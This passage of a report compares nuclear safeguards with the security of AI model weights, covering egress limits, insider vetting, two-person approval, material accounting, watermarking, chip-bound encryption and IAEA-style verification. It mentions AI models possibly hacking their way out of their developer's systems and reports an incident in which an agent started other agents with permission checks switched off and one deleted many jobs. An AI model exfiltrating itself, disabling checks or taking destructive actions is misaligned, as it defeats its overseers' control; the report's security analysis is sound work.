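| Kimi K3 at two bytes per weight (5.6 TB) | 75 minutes | 12 hours | 65 days |
| Kimi K3 as published (1.56 TB) | 21 minutes | 3.5 hours | 18 days |

Anyone can download Kimi K3, so nobody needs to steal it, but its size is realistic. Its two rows show that copying out the same model takes 65 days, or 18 if it is stored more compactly. A company should therefore base its limit on the smallest version of the file that would still be worth stealing.

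As with a vault door, the delay is useful only if somebody notices in time. Security teams can respond quickly to a problem but learn of it late. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use its restricted Mythos Preview model. According to ai.rud.is, the model was reachable for roughly two weeks, and Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. The key gave no access to weights, but someone copying a 2-terabyte file at 1 megabyte per second for those two weeks would have obtained about 60% of it.

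The limit also has to be high enough to serve customers. One megabyte per second carries roughly 250,000 tokens of text, enough for about 5,000 people each receiving 50 tokens a second. A service with millions of users needs far more, and images and video need more still. Engineers also sometimes have to move the weights between data centres. A company would therefore need separate limits for customers' answers, routine internal traffic and the few approved routes for moving weights. It would also have to track the total data leaving over weeks, because a cap on speed alone would not stop a slow leak.

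Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's egress limits as preliminary and more experimental than its other controls. Anthropic expected that "over time" it would become very difficult to copy out the weights before anyone noticed, which implies that this wasn't yet the case in May 2025. An early benefit of the limits was that engineers had to find out what was leaving the network and why. The limits also helped the company prepare to cut the weights off from outside networks completely, which it thought might eventually be necessary.

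By August 2026 Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so someone has to permit each connection. This is safer than a speed limit alone. The company has not said how fast data can leave through the permitted connections, and publishing that speed might help an attacker. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether stealing Claude's weights would take an hour or a month.

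### The thief with a pass

An employee with a pass does not set off sensors, and can choose when to steal and spread the theft over months. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a long-serving engineer at the Luch research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, in more than 20 small portions over several months. He kept it on his balcony. The institute allowed for small processing losses in its accounts, and Smirnov's thefts stayed within that allowance. Police caught him by accident at the local railway station, when they stopped acquaintances of his over stolen batteries.

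The stolen uranium contained about 1.4 kg of uranium-235, which made it Category II material but only about an eighteenth of a significant quantity. Smirnov later said he had wanted the money for a refrigerator and a stove.

Guards and fences were irrelevant here. Radiation detectors at the gates, the nearest equivalent of an egress limit, might have caught him, but Luch had none. He was also alone with the uranium often enough to fill his containers. A background check when he was hired would probably have found nothing, because the inflation that wiped out the value of his pay came many years later.

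Nuclear employers therefore repeat their checks. The US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program covers people with access to nuclear weapons or Category I material, among others. They must be recertified every year, with a medical assessment and a supervisor's review, and they take random drug tests. The aim is to notice debt, illness or a grudge before it leads to theft. The program is intrusive, and many software engineers would presumably refuse to work under it.

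AI companies have started to build something similar. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, cites figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired nine people for counter-espionage work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Most salaries in the field are between $200,000 and $500,000. The figures count hires rather than team size and depend on how Revelio classifies jobs, but the upward trend in hiring is clear enough.

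*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence services for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching colleagues. Anthropic warns in its stock-market filing that people have applied for jobs under false identities, and that foreign states or competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. A careful check at hiring might expose a false identity, but it would do little about pressure that begins two years later.

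Senior people pose a particular problem. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an approach to an executive may start with a business introduction or on a dating app, long before anyone asks for a secret. According to Ma, the executive may be too attached to listen by the time a security officer objects. A nuclear plant's director can't simply overrule the person guarding the vault, and an AI company needs to put the same limit on its founders.

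### Two people and many compartments

The two-person rule exists because vetting sometimes fails. For the most sensitive nuclear areas, INFCIRC/225 recommends constant surveillance whenever anyone is inside, and colleagues can provide it by watching each other. Each must be able to see what the other is doing, pay attention to it, and know the normal procedure well enough to recognise when something is wrong. If Luch had enforced such a rule, Smirnov would have needed an accomplice or a partner who failed to notice what he was doing.

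Anthropic's version of two-person control requires an employee who wants access to weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's permission at the time of the request. A thief who takes over one employee's account therefore still needs somebody else to agree. The permission expires automatically.

This is weaker than the nuclear rule in one respect, because the approver sees only a request and a reason, whereas the second person in a vault sees the act itself. An engineer could get access for a good reason and then use it for something else, which the company would discover only through logs or another control. Approval can also become a habit if colleagues approve hundreds of honest requests and never refuse one, and it then gives little protection. A company could test for this by sending its approvers fake bad requests and counting how many they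 refuse, much as nuclear sites stage mock attacks.

Compartments reduce how much one person could steal or reveal. In a nuclear plant, the employee who can open the vault shouldn't also be able to switch off its alarm or alter the stock records. In October 2024 Anthropic planned several clearance levels, separate compartments for different kinds of secrets, and research tools that would let people work without direct access to the weights. These tools are probably the most useful part of the plan, since nobody has to review access requests from researchers who never need the weights.

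A recent criminal case at OpenAI shows both the use and the limits of compartments. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), prosecutors allege that an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025 hid a recorder in a television in an executive conference room on about 28 September 2026. Staff found it two days later. The engineer was not authorized to attend meetings there, and security cameras had recorded him near the room on several dates.

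*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, the company's access rules kept him out of the meetings, so he had to risk planting a device that somebody could find. But the room had no camera of its own at the time. He was also allegedly trying to record conversations, which would not be protected by limiting egress or requiring a second person to approve access to the weights. At least one company had anticipated this threat, as Anthropic's 2024 plans included sweeps for hidden listening devices.

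### The controls Anthropic has published

Anthropic listed ten main controls for protecting its model weights in February 2026, and its August report listed the same ten. The table groups most of them by what they do and gives the nearest nuclear equivalent.

| Control | Nearest nuclear equivalent | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | Vault walls and doors | Someone noticing before the copying finishes |
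| Two-party approval | Two-person rule | Approvers who are willing to refuse |
| Hardware keys and approved devices | Passes and guarded gates | An honest holder |
| Approved software only | Searching what people bring in | Care over what goes on the list |
| Separate network zones | Protected area with an inner area | Few connections between zones |
| Central monitoring | Alarm station | Staff with time to investigate |

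Hardware keys work only with the genuine login page, so an employee who falls for a fake page doesn't give away anything useful. The rule on approved software stops an unknown program from running on a company laptop, however it got there. Anthropic credits the rule mainly with blocking less sophisticated malicious software. Stolen logins are also less useful because users of accounts with special powers have to log in again every hour, and systems block sensitive operations from unapproved locations, even with valid credentials.

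Much of the list therefore deals with outsiders who have obtained an employee's login, which makes sense because this is a common way into any company. Far fewer of the controls would stop an employee from misusing access the company gave them. Two-party approval is the main one, and egress limits and the ban on storing weights outside approved cloud locations also help.

The gap matches ASL-3's exclusion of "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. The definition depends only on a person's access, although the term suggests trained spies. Smirnov would have been a sophisticated insider under an equivalent nuclear definition, and a site with the same exclusion would not have been trying to stop him. Anthropic does apply controls to this group, but it doesn't claim that they are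 enough.

Decoys are cheap, and nuclear sites can't easily copy them. Anthropic planned in 2024 to plant fake model weights and watch for anyone who touched them. Honest employees have little reason to open a decoy, so an alarm from one is much more likely to be real than an ordinary alarm, which wildlife could set off at Y-12.

### Do the cloud provider's staff count as insiders?

Anthropic sells access to its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the weights are stored on machines that other companies run. Anthropic says these partners must apply equivalent controls, including access approval, logs and protection against their own insiders. But when Microsoft became a host in November 2025, a critic argued that Anthropic was breaking its own policy.

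The policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. The critic reasoned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are large enough to have such teams and compete with Anthropic in AI. With an executive's backing, a team could have unlimited physical access to machines running Claude, and it is very hard to protect a computer from someone with that access. The critic didn't expect any of the three companies to try it, since getting caught would be ruinous, but pointed out that the policy promised security against this class of attacker whether or not an attack was likely.

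A senior security official at Anthropic replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every cloud environment. Another member of staff replied that the scenario was out of scope, because the exclusion of sophisticated insiders covers people at a cloud provider as well as Anthropic's employees. This reading counts anyone with authorised access as an insider, whoever employs them, and security professionals often use the word that way. He also doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to weights.

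The critic answered that almost nobody outside Anthropic would read "insider" that way, and that a data-centre manager may be able to reach the machines without being authorised to touch the weights. The staff member agreed that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights", and said he would push for clearer wording. Others defended the cloud companies by pointing out that the better providers design their hardware so that their own operators cannot access a customer's data, and that outside reviewers have examined at least one such design.

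The critic seems to have the better case on the wording. The policy listed "internal employees" and corporate espionage teams separately, and a reader would naturally put a rival's staff in the second group. Three months later, Anthropic still used the same definition and did not say whether it covered cloud staff. The two sides were fairly close on how likely such a theft was, but they disagreed about whether a public security promise should depend on the attacker's motives.

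Nuclear regulation handles this more simply. In the United States, anyone who wants unescorted access to a power reactor's protected area must pass the same kind of checks, whether they work for the utility or a contractor. Treating contractors as insiders therefore means vetting them. Anthropic's policy, however, does not promise protection against contractors it classes as insiders, which is odd because insiders need more scrutiny. A regulator writing rules for weights would do better to list everyone who can reach the machines and make the developer responsible for having them checked.

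### Where guards and vaults are no help

Plutonium is safest left untouched, and a store can stay sealed for years, so two people can attend each opening. Companies earn money from model weights only while the weights are loaded into chips and running, often on thousands of machines in several countries. Software loads them automatically whenever demand rises or a machine fails. No company could ask two people to approve each of these operations, so the two-person rule has to cover human access, and other controls have to cover automated access. Anthropic's cuts to standing access therefore covered both human and automated accounts. Locking weights to particular hardware might further narrow the gap this rule leaves.

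P_N also has to mean something different when the thief is on another continent. Guards can arrest or shoot an intruder at the vault, whereas a defender facing a remote attacker can cut the connection and cancel the stolen login. An automated system can do both within seconds, faster than any guard force could respond, but the attacker is unharmed and can try again the next day.

The more often attackers can try, the less likely a system is to stop them every time. With a P_E of 0.68, the chance of stopping five independent attacks in a row is 0.68⁵, or about 15%. Even a system that stops 99% of attempts has only a 37% chance of stopping 100 in a row. Real attempts aren't independent, because the defender can fix weaknesses that earlier attempts exposed and the attacker also learns. Still, protection that would be excellent against a single armed raid may be poor against an intelligence service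 that loses almost nothing when an attempt fails.

If thieves get plutonium past the fence, the police can still chase them, and the state can search for the material and return it to the vault. But once a complete copy of the weights has left, nobody can be sure of recovering every copy, so all the delay has to come before the transfer finishes.

Finally, unlike plutonium, an AI model might take part in its own theft. Anthropic now lists the possibility of its own models hacking their way out of its systems as a security risk. AI agents already do much of the company's work, with access that once would have belonged to an employee. In one incident from the August report, as described by ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and no automatic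 monitoring covered any of this. One of the agents deleted a large number of jobs, probably by mistake, and the company found out only because the jobs had disappeared.

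## Counting what is held: material accounting, and what can replace it for files

Guards and alarms can miss a thief, so nuclear plants also measure their material regularly and compare the result with the amount they should have according to their records. A shortfall may reveal a theft that nobody saw. The method works well for a vault of sealed cans but badly for a large chemical plant. It doesn't work at all for model weights, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place.

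### The material balance

To draw up a balance, a plant adds what came in over a period to what it had at the start, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with what it can measure at the end. Accountants call the difference material unaccounted for, or MUF. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* has the formula that the IAEA uses:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Here PB is the stock at the beginning, X is everything added, Y is everything removed and PE is the stock measured at the end. A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg should have 600 kg left. If it finds 570 kg, its MUF is 30 kg.

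At a store of sealed cans or fuel assemblies, staff only have to count, so the MUF should be zero. If a can is missing, somebody has either made a mistake or taken it. Staff at a plant that processes powders and liquids have to weigh and sample them, so some MUF is normal. It can be negative, when staff measure more material than the records show.

*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) describes the usual causes of a shortfall in nuclear material: powder sticks in the cracks and pores of the equipment, scrap and waste are hard to measure, and staff make bad estimates. Theft produces the same shortfall, and the plant may have to take its equipment apart to find the cause.

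### How a bomb's worth can disappear in the error

Nuclear material is hardest to account for at reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel and separate out the plutonium. Suppose a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements have a combined error of 1%. The standard deviation of its material unaccounted for (MUF), which is the typical size of the error, is 80 kg. Even if nobody steals anything, the MUF will be above 80 kg or below −80 kg about one year in three.

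Inspectors therefore need an alarm level that honest plants will rarely reach. To keep false alarms to 5%, they have to set it at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. A theft of exactly 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, since measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To be 95% sure of an alarm, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

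E = (1.645 + 1.645) × 0.01 × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is about 33 significant quantities. If someone stole one of them (8 kg), the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to about 6%.

In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this calculation for the Rokkasho plant in Japan (reported in Lyman 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*). His result was 246 kg, which implies that the plant would handle about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year.

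The IAEA's goal is to detect the loss of 8 kg within a month, and its advisers recommended a detection probability of 90 to 95%. The agency acknowledged it couldn't achieve this at large plants, and for a time it used a looser standard based on what the instruments could detect. By 1991 it had dropped that standard from its criteria. Some people saw this as a move towards stricter accounting, but Lyman suggests it could also have been a way to hide embarrassing results.

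Drawing up balances more often should make smaller losses detectable. In a 50-week year, the same plant handles 160 kg a week, so a standard deviation of 1% is 1.6 kg, and the detectable loss falls to about 5 kg, less than a significant quantity. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, because staff have to clean out the equipment first. A plant that wants weekly figures has to estimate what is inside running equipment, which brings back some of the error. A thief could also take 160 g a week, a tenth of the standard deviation, and have 8 kg by the end of the year.

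Inspectors could lower the alarm threshold instead, but they would then interrupt work more often at plants where no material has been diverted. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who get too many false alarms may ignore them or switch the system off. Guards at Y-12 had similarly become used to false alarms.

### What real plants have lost track of

A plant in Tokai, Japan, that made reactor fuel from plutonium had a MUF of about 69 kg by 1994. Its operator believed the powder was stuck inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handle plutonium. That was plausible, but the instruments for measuring stuck powder had an error of about 15%, or 10 kg, so the IAEA couldn't rule out that a bomb's worth had left the plant. It asked the operator to cut the boxes open, and the operator refused until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. The clean-out cost $100 million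 and took until November 1996. The remaining MUF was "less than 10 kilograms", which could still be more than a significant quantity.

The reprocessing plant at Tokai had a bigger gap. In 2003 Japan admitted that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium over its lifetime than the incoming fuel should have contained, a shortfall of nearly 3%. A few months later Japan attributed 147 kg to waste, scraps of fuel cladding and radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could have measured the waste well enough to produce such exact figures.

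Accounting worked better at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, but it was slow. The operator had claimed in 2001 that its near-real-time accounting was fully working, yet a broken pipe later leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium for around eight months before anyone noticed. Several safety indicators were faulty, and the first warning came in March 2005 from the accounting department, which had noticed that the plant was measuring less material than it should have received. Staff took another month to confirm the leak.

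There is no public evidence that anyone stole plutonium from these plants, but for years their operators could not have ruled out a theft. Lyman and Kuperman are critics of the plutonium industry and chose cases where the accounting had gone badly. The IAEA also doesn't rely on the material balance alone; it puts seals on tanks and points cameras at fuel ponds. But seals and cameras can't cover every pipe and valve in a reprocessing plant, and the limits on accounting follow from simple, well-accepted statistics.

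### Why a copied file never goes missing

A company can measure its weights with effectively zero error. It can compute a hash, a short string of characters derived from the whole file, which will almost certainly change if even one bit of the file changes. A file also has no equivalent of the nuclear material that collects as dust in a plant's pipes and is hard to measure.

Now suppose someone steals the weights. The company had one file at the start of the month, received none, sent out none that it knows of, and has one at the end. Its MUF is zero and the hash matches, even though the thief has a working copy. More precise measurement would help at Tokai, but it would not reveal this theft.

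A copy does have to travel, so a company could try to balance its outgoing data instead, comparing the amount that left the network with the amount that its customers and engineers had reason to receive. The company can count the bytes exactly, but it can only estimate how many were legitimate. If it sends out 50 terabytes in a month and can explain the total to within 1%, the standard deviation is half a terabyte. By the same formula as before, a theft would have to reach about 1.6 terabytes, roughly the size of the published Kimi K3 file, for a 95% chance of detection. Detection would be harder at a busier service, or if the attacker spread the copying over several months. This balance is a useful addition to an egress limit, but, as at a reprocessing plant, a small percentage error in a large flow can hide a significant theft.

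### Getting the material back

When police seize stolen uranium, the thief no longer has it. In December 1994, for example, Czech police recovered 2.72 kg of HEU in Prague. One count of publicly reported seizures from 1992 onwards found 21 cases involving a total of 19.7 kg of weapon-usable material, nearly all of it HEU. That is less than one significant quantity.

Material that is much less dangerous goes missing far more often. The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database covers all kinds of nuclear and radioactive material that have left official control. States reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA judged that 359 were, or probably were, connected with trafficking or malicious use. It could not determine the intent in 1,120 and thought the other 3,147 were probably innocent. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts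 reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) explains that most of the stolen or lost items were radioactive sources from industry or medicine. These sources cannot be made into a nuclear explosive.

Even stolen physical objects are often not recovered. The database includes 730 thefts and attempted thefts, about 400 of them during transport, and the material is still missing in more than 59% of the transport cases. But a physical object can at least be searched for, and finding it ends the danger from that theft.

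With weights, finding one copy doesn't end the danger. A court can order someone to delete a file, but it can't check every drive that person has ever used. After Meta's weights leaked in 2023, the company got some download links taken down, but many people already had the file by then.

### What a clean record proves

Some of the most worrying nuclear thefts came to light only because the material turned up. The investigative newsroom Center for Public Integrity (2015) reported that authorities had seized highly enriched uranium in identical packaging in Bulgaria in 1999, Paris in 2001 and Moldova in 2011. Western officials suspected a single Russian source with more to sell. Russia would not help, or even acknowledge that any of its material was missing.

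The packages of weapon-grade material that appeared from 1999 onwards, including the one seized in Bulgaria, suggest that a supply had existed without anyone reporting a loss. The public record just before the Bulgarian seizure showed little sign of this, with no confirmed cases of trafficking in such material between January 1995 and December 1997.

The public record on model weights is even emptier, with apparently no confirmed theft up to early December 2026. How reassuring this is depends on how likely a theft is to become public. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thought there was a 20% chance that a frontier model had been stolen. If nine in ten thefts became public, the lack of a confirmed theft should reduce that estimate to about 2%. If only three in ten did, the estimate should fall to about 15%.

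The lower figure for the chance that a theft becomes public seems more realistic for state spies. A company that noticed the copying might keep quiet, and a state that had gone to so much trouble would be unlikely to publish or sell the weights. Thefts by amateurs and activists are more likely to surface, since they often want to show off or share what they took. The lack of public reports is therefore decent evidence that amateurs haven't been stealing frontier models, but poor evidence about whether intelligence services have.

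A confidential database of incidents would make the record more informative. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked trusted systems for sharing information about threats and incidents as the field's second most important need, after a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. The IAEA's database is a reasonable model. Reporting is voluntary and only the 145 participating states have full access, which makes it less embarrassing to admit a loss. States can also report late. They reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 the year before, and the IAEA attributes the increase to reports of older cases. But the Russian example shows that, in a voluntary system, the holder with the most to hide can stay silent.

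### Registers, logs and marks

A company can count its own copies of a model's weights, though not the copies that thieves have. A register of authorised copies would record where each one is, which version of the model it contains, who approved it and when it must be deleted. Staff would then search the company's storage and compare what they found with the register. Unlike nuclear accountants, who check for missing material, they would be looking for extra copies, such as a forgotten backup, a compressed version on a test server, or a file that an insider has set aside to take out later.

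A search for exact duplicates would miss a copy that an engineer has trained a little further or stored at lower numerical precision. Such a copy has a different hash but may be just as valuable. The search would therefore have to look for any large file that resembles weights, including the intermediate versions that developers save during training. It would still cover only the company's own systems.

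Registers also go out of date. The Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear Negligence* (2018) describes how, until 2004, American records listed at least a pound of plutonium and 45 pounds of HEU (about 20 kg), lent out from military stocks, as securely stored when the material was in fact missing. The error came to light only after somebody went and looked, and a company that filled in a register once and never checked it would miss such errors too.

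Access logs, which record who opened the weights and when, are closer to the IAEA's seals and cameras. If a seal is intact, inspectors can assume that the contents haven't changed since the last count. Inspectors call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge", and they lost it in Iran. In June 2026, after military strikes and a period of restricted access, the IAEA still had to locate roughly 450 kg of HEU there. In RFE/RL's *The IAEA Faces a New Nuclear Puzzle Inside Iran* (2026), former officials said that finding it should come first and that success would depend on how much access the inspectors got.

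After a gap in monitoring, inspectors can measure uranium again if they get into the right building. A gap in the logs for model weights is permanent, because copying leaves the original weights in place and a later count can't reveal it. Logs therefore matter more for weights than seals do for uranium. They need to be on a separate system that the people they record can't alter, and someone should treat an hour of missing entries as a possible theft. Even complete logs may miss an attacker who reads the weights directly from a machine's memory.

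Marking each copy of a model can help a developer trace a leak. The developer makes tiny changes to the weights, different for each recipient, that don't noticeably affect the model's answers. If a copy later appears online, the developer can check which set of changes it contains. When an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model in January 2024, Mistral's chief executive said the leaked version carried a watermark, which may be how Mistral traced it. The matching packages of HEU served a similar purpose by accident, linking three seizures in three countries.

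A mark can discourage an employee or customer who fears getting caught, though identifying the source of a leak doesn't bring the weights back. A mark is much less useful against a spy agency, which would run the model in private and never give the owner a file to examine. Thieves may also be able to weaken a mark by training the model further, or find it by comparing two copies with different marks.

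### Locking the weights to chips that can be counted

Encryption could make a stolen copy of the weights useless. The developer would encrypt the weights and allow only approved chips to decrypt them. Each chip would use its own secret, built in at the factory, to prove its identity and show that it was running approved software. A key server would check the proof and send the decryption key in a form that only that chip could read. The chip would then decrypt the weights inside a protected area.

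This would make accounting possible again, because approved chips are physical objects with serial numbers, and a stolen one would be missing from its rack. The MUF should be zero, as at a store of sealed cans. Of the measures in this section, this one also comes closest to recovering stolen weights. If chips had to renew their permission every day, the developer could refuse to renew it for the missing ones, and the copies on them would stop working.

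The decryption key is typically only 32 bytes long, so an egress limit would not slow its theft, and a thief could write it on a piece of paper. Someone who had the encrypted file and extracted the key from a single chip could run the model on any suitable hardware, as often as they liked. The scheme therefore depends on the key never leaving the chips in readable form.

Current hardware can't guarantee that. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They connected a device costing under $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors. They also used the attack to undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so guards and vetting would still matter, especially at data centres that belong to someone else.

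Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing for weights and other key components fourth in importance, and a purpose-built, tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Companies can't yet buy such a module, and the experts want the industry to design one. It would probably protect finished models first, because weights change constantly during training, researchers want to examine them, and every chip in the training cluster would need the same protection. A company would also have to guard the procedure for approving new chips, since a thief who got one fraudulent chip approved wouldn't need to break any of the others.

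### Who would check the count?

A company that locks its weights to chips can count the chips itself. If governments also wanted to rely on the count, someone independent would have to verify it. The IAEA has decades of experience with that kind of work.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviews 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge whether a state is keeping its promises. Each relies on the state's reports, the agency's own inspections or other information, such as news and satellite images. Krawec looks for an AI counterpart to each tool and asks how technically difficult it would be, whether it would need countries to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start. The paper discusses three tools in detail. The last column of the table covers what each could do about stolen weights, a purpose Krawec did not have in mind.

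| IAEA tool | Counterpart for AI | Krawec's rating | Use against theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources, updated twice a day and checked by analysts | Public database of model releases, research, leaks and chip shipments | High: independent researchers could build it | Could spot a leaked model online, but not one in secret use |
| Voluntary reports beyond a state's legal duties | Companies publish incidents, audits and test results | Medium: depends on companies' goodwill | Could reveal thefts that companies have noticed |
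| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of the hardware in a data centre | Low: needs a central body with power to demand it | Could support a count of approved chips |

The itemised list at a nuclear site covers the material itself, including its type, quantity, location and form. Krawec's version for AI covers chips, memory and even cooling systems, but not weights. That seems the right choice, because only the hardware can still be counted after a theft.

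Krawec rates the list as the least feasible of the three because it would need an international authority that doesn't exist. That may be too pessimistic for weight security. A national regulator could demand the same list from companies in its territory, as nuclear regulators already do for nuclear material. It would have no power over data centres abroad, but it could find out whether its own companies know where their approved chips are.

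Public databases and voluntary company reports would be the easiest tools to start, but they are also the least useful against a competent thief. A database contains only what people have published, and the reports contain only what companies have noticed and chosen to share. Krawec recommends combining several sources so that each can expose errors in the others, as the IAEA does, but this wouldn't reveal a theft that left no trace in any of them.

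Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examines how well verification has worked for treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American agreements with the Soviet Union and later Russia to limit them, and bans on testing. In each group, the strongest system in wide use had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious cheating. Earlier and weaker systems did worse. The IAEA's original inspections concentrated on sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments gave the agency wider powers after Iraq came close to building a bomb using secret sites.

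This record is encouraging, but "no known failures" has the same weakness as "no known thefts". The strongest systems were rarely tested, and a successful cheat would not appear in the count. Secret nuclear sites are also easier to find than secret copies of a model. To make HEU, a state needs buildings, equipment and imports that satellites and spies can detect, whereas to run a stolen model it needs only some of the chips it already has, in a data centre that would look like any other from outside.

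Verification works better when inspectors can watch physical objects. At three missile factories, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union each let up to 30 of the other side's monitors live nearby and check every outgoing shipment large enough to contain a banned missile, without having to enter the factories. Monitors could similarly watch a data centre's loading bay and notice chips going out, but weights can leave through a cable in pieces of any size.

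Baker's proposals accordingly concentrate on chips. To check whether companies follow rules on training models, inspectors would verify that chips are where their owners claim and that nobody has tampered with their built-in monitoring features. Counting chips that hold locked weights would require much the same inspections. Baker roughly estimates that the inspections would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear inspections, on which the IAEA spent about $150 million in 2022. The estimate excludes the cost of developing and making the chips, and Baker acknowledges that the technology for inspecting them without exposing their owners' secrets still needs work.

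Detailed declarations can be useful even when they are dishonest, because a detailed lie is easier to catch. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. A company that had to list every approved chip by serial number and location would give inspectors thousands of claims to check against purchase records and electricity use, or by visiting the racks.

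Baker also recommends starting before the system is complete. Nuclear inspections covered only research reactors at first and later expanded to all of a state's nuclear facilities. The two superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. A first register of chips could be limited too, perhaps to the data centres that hold a company's most capable model.

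## What states have promised: the physical protection convention and a possible convention on weights

States also started small with their first treaty on guarding nuclear material, the physical protection convention of 1980, which set binding levels of protection only for shipments between countries. They took another 25 years to agree to extend it to the plants and storage sites where most material is kept, and the extension took effect almost 11 years after that.

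### Why the treaty began with shipments

In the 1970s governments began to worry that terrorists or criminals might steal nuclear material. The IAEA's INFCIRC/225 was only advice. In 1975 a binding agreement was called for by a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have given up nuclear weapons. The IAEA circulated a draft, and 58 states and Euratom, the European atomic energy community, took part in negotiations that ended in October 1979. The resulting convention took effect in February 1987, after 21 states had ratified it.

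The negotiators disagreed about whether to cover military material and material that never leaves a country. As a compromise, Article 2 of *The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* limits the convention to civilian material and limits its required levels of protection to international transport. The articles on crimes, extradition and recovering stolen material also apply to civilian material within a country, but each state kept its "sovereign rights" over how to guard that material.

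States probably found it easier to agree on protecting international shipments because these clearly affect more than one country. When plutonium travels by sea from France to Japan, each government depends on the other's precautions. A vault inside one country looked like a domestic matter, even though a thief could carry its contents across a border.

The transport rules also affected states that never joined, because they had to meet the convention's standard to trade nuclear material with members. Under Article 4, a party may not export nuclear material to anyone without assurances that it will be protected on the way, or import it from a non-party without the same assurances.

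### What the 2005 Amendment changed

By the late 1990s many governments thought the convention was too narrow. Experts worked on a revision from 2001, and in July 2005 a conference of 88 states adopted the Amendment by consensus. Each party must now protect civilian material in use, storage and transport, find and recover anything stolen, protect nuclear facilities against sabotage, and limit the release of radiation if sabotage succeeds. Each party must also have laws for this and an authority to enforce them. The NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Security* (2026), a collection of treaties and related documents, contains the full text.

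The Amendment also lists twelve fundamental principles, five of which allocate responsibility. A state is responsible for protecting material on its territory, and material in international transport until another state takes over. It should have a system of licences, inspections and penalties, and a regulator independent of the bodies that promote nuclear energy. Licence holders should have the prime responsibility for guarding the material. The other seven principles describe good practice: a culture of taking security seriously, an up-to-date assessment of the threat, protection graded by risk, several layers of defence, quality checks, rehearsed emergency plans, and secrecy about details that would help an attacker.

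Much of the delay before May 2016 came from the convention's own rules. An amendment takes effect only when two-thirds of the parties have ratified it, so states that joined the original convention without ratifying the amendment made the target harder to reach. The target rose from 75 ratifications in 2005 to 102 in April 2016, when the convention had 152 parties and Nicaragua's ratification met the target. States also had to pass new criminal laws before ratifying, and the US Congress didn't do so until June 2015.

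The convention now has 165 parties, of which 138 have joined the Amendment, according to the IAEA's *Marking a Milestone*. The other 27 are bound only by the original's narrower duties. The member list in the OECD NEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* includes every country with nuclear weapons except North Korea. The list also omits Iran, which has a power reactor.

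The parties held their first review conference on the amended convention in Vienna in the spring of 2022, about a month after Russia invaded Ukraine. They still agreed on a detailed outcome document, and a majority asked the IAEA to hold another conference within six years. It is due on 5–9 April 2027. Two years later, however, ministers at the IAEA's 2024 conference on nuclear security couldn't agree on a joint declaration, though they had issued one at the previous conference in 2020. Neakrase (2025), in *A Roadmap to the 2027 A/CPPNM Review Conference*, thinks that senior politicians have paid less attention to nuclear security since the nuclear security summits ended in 2016. Neakrase works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that campaigns for stronger nuclear security.

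### What happens after a theft

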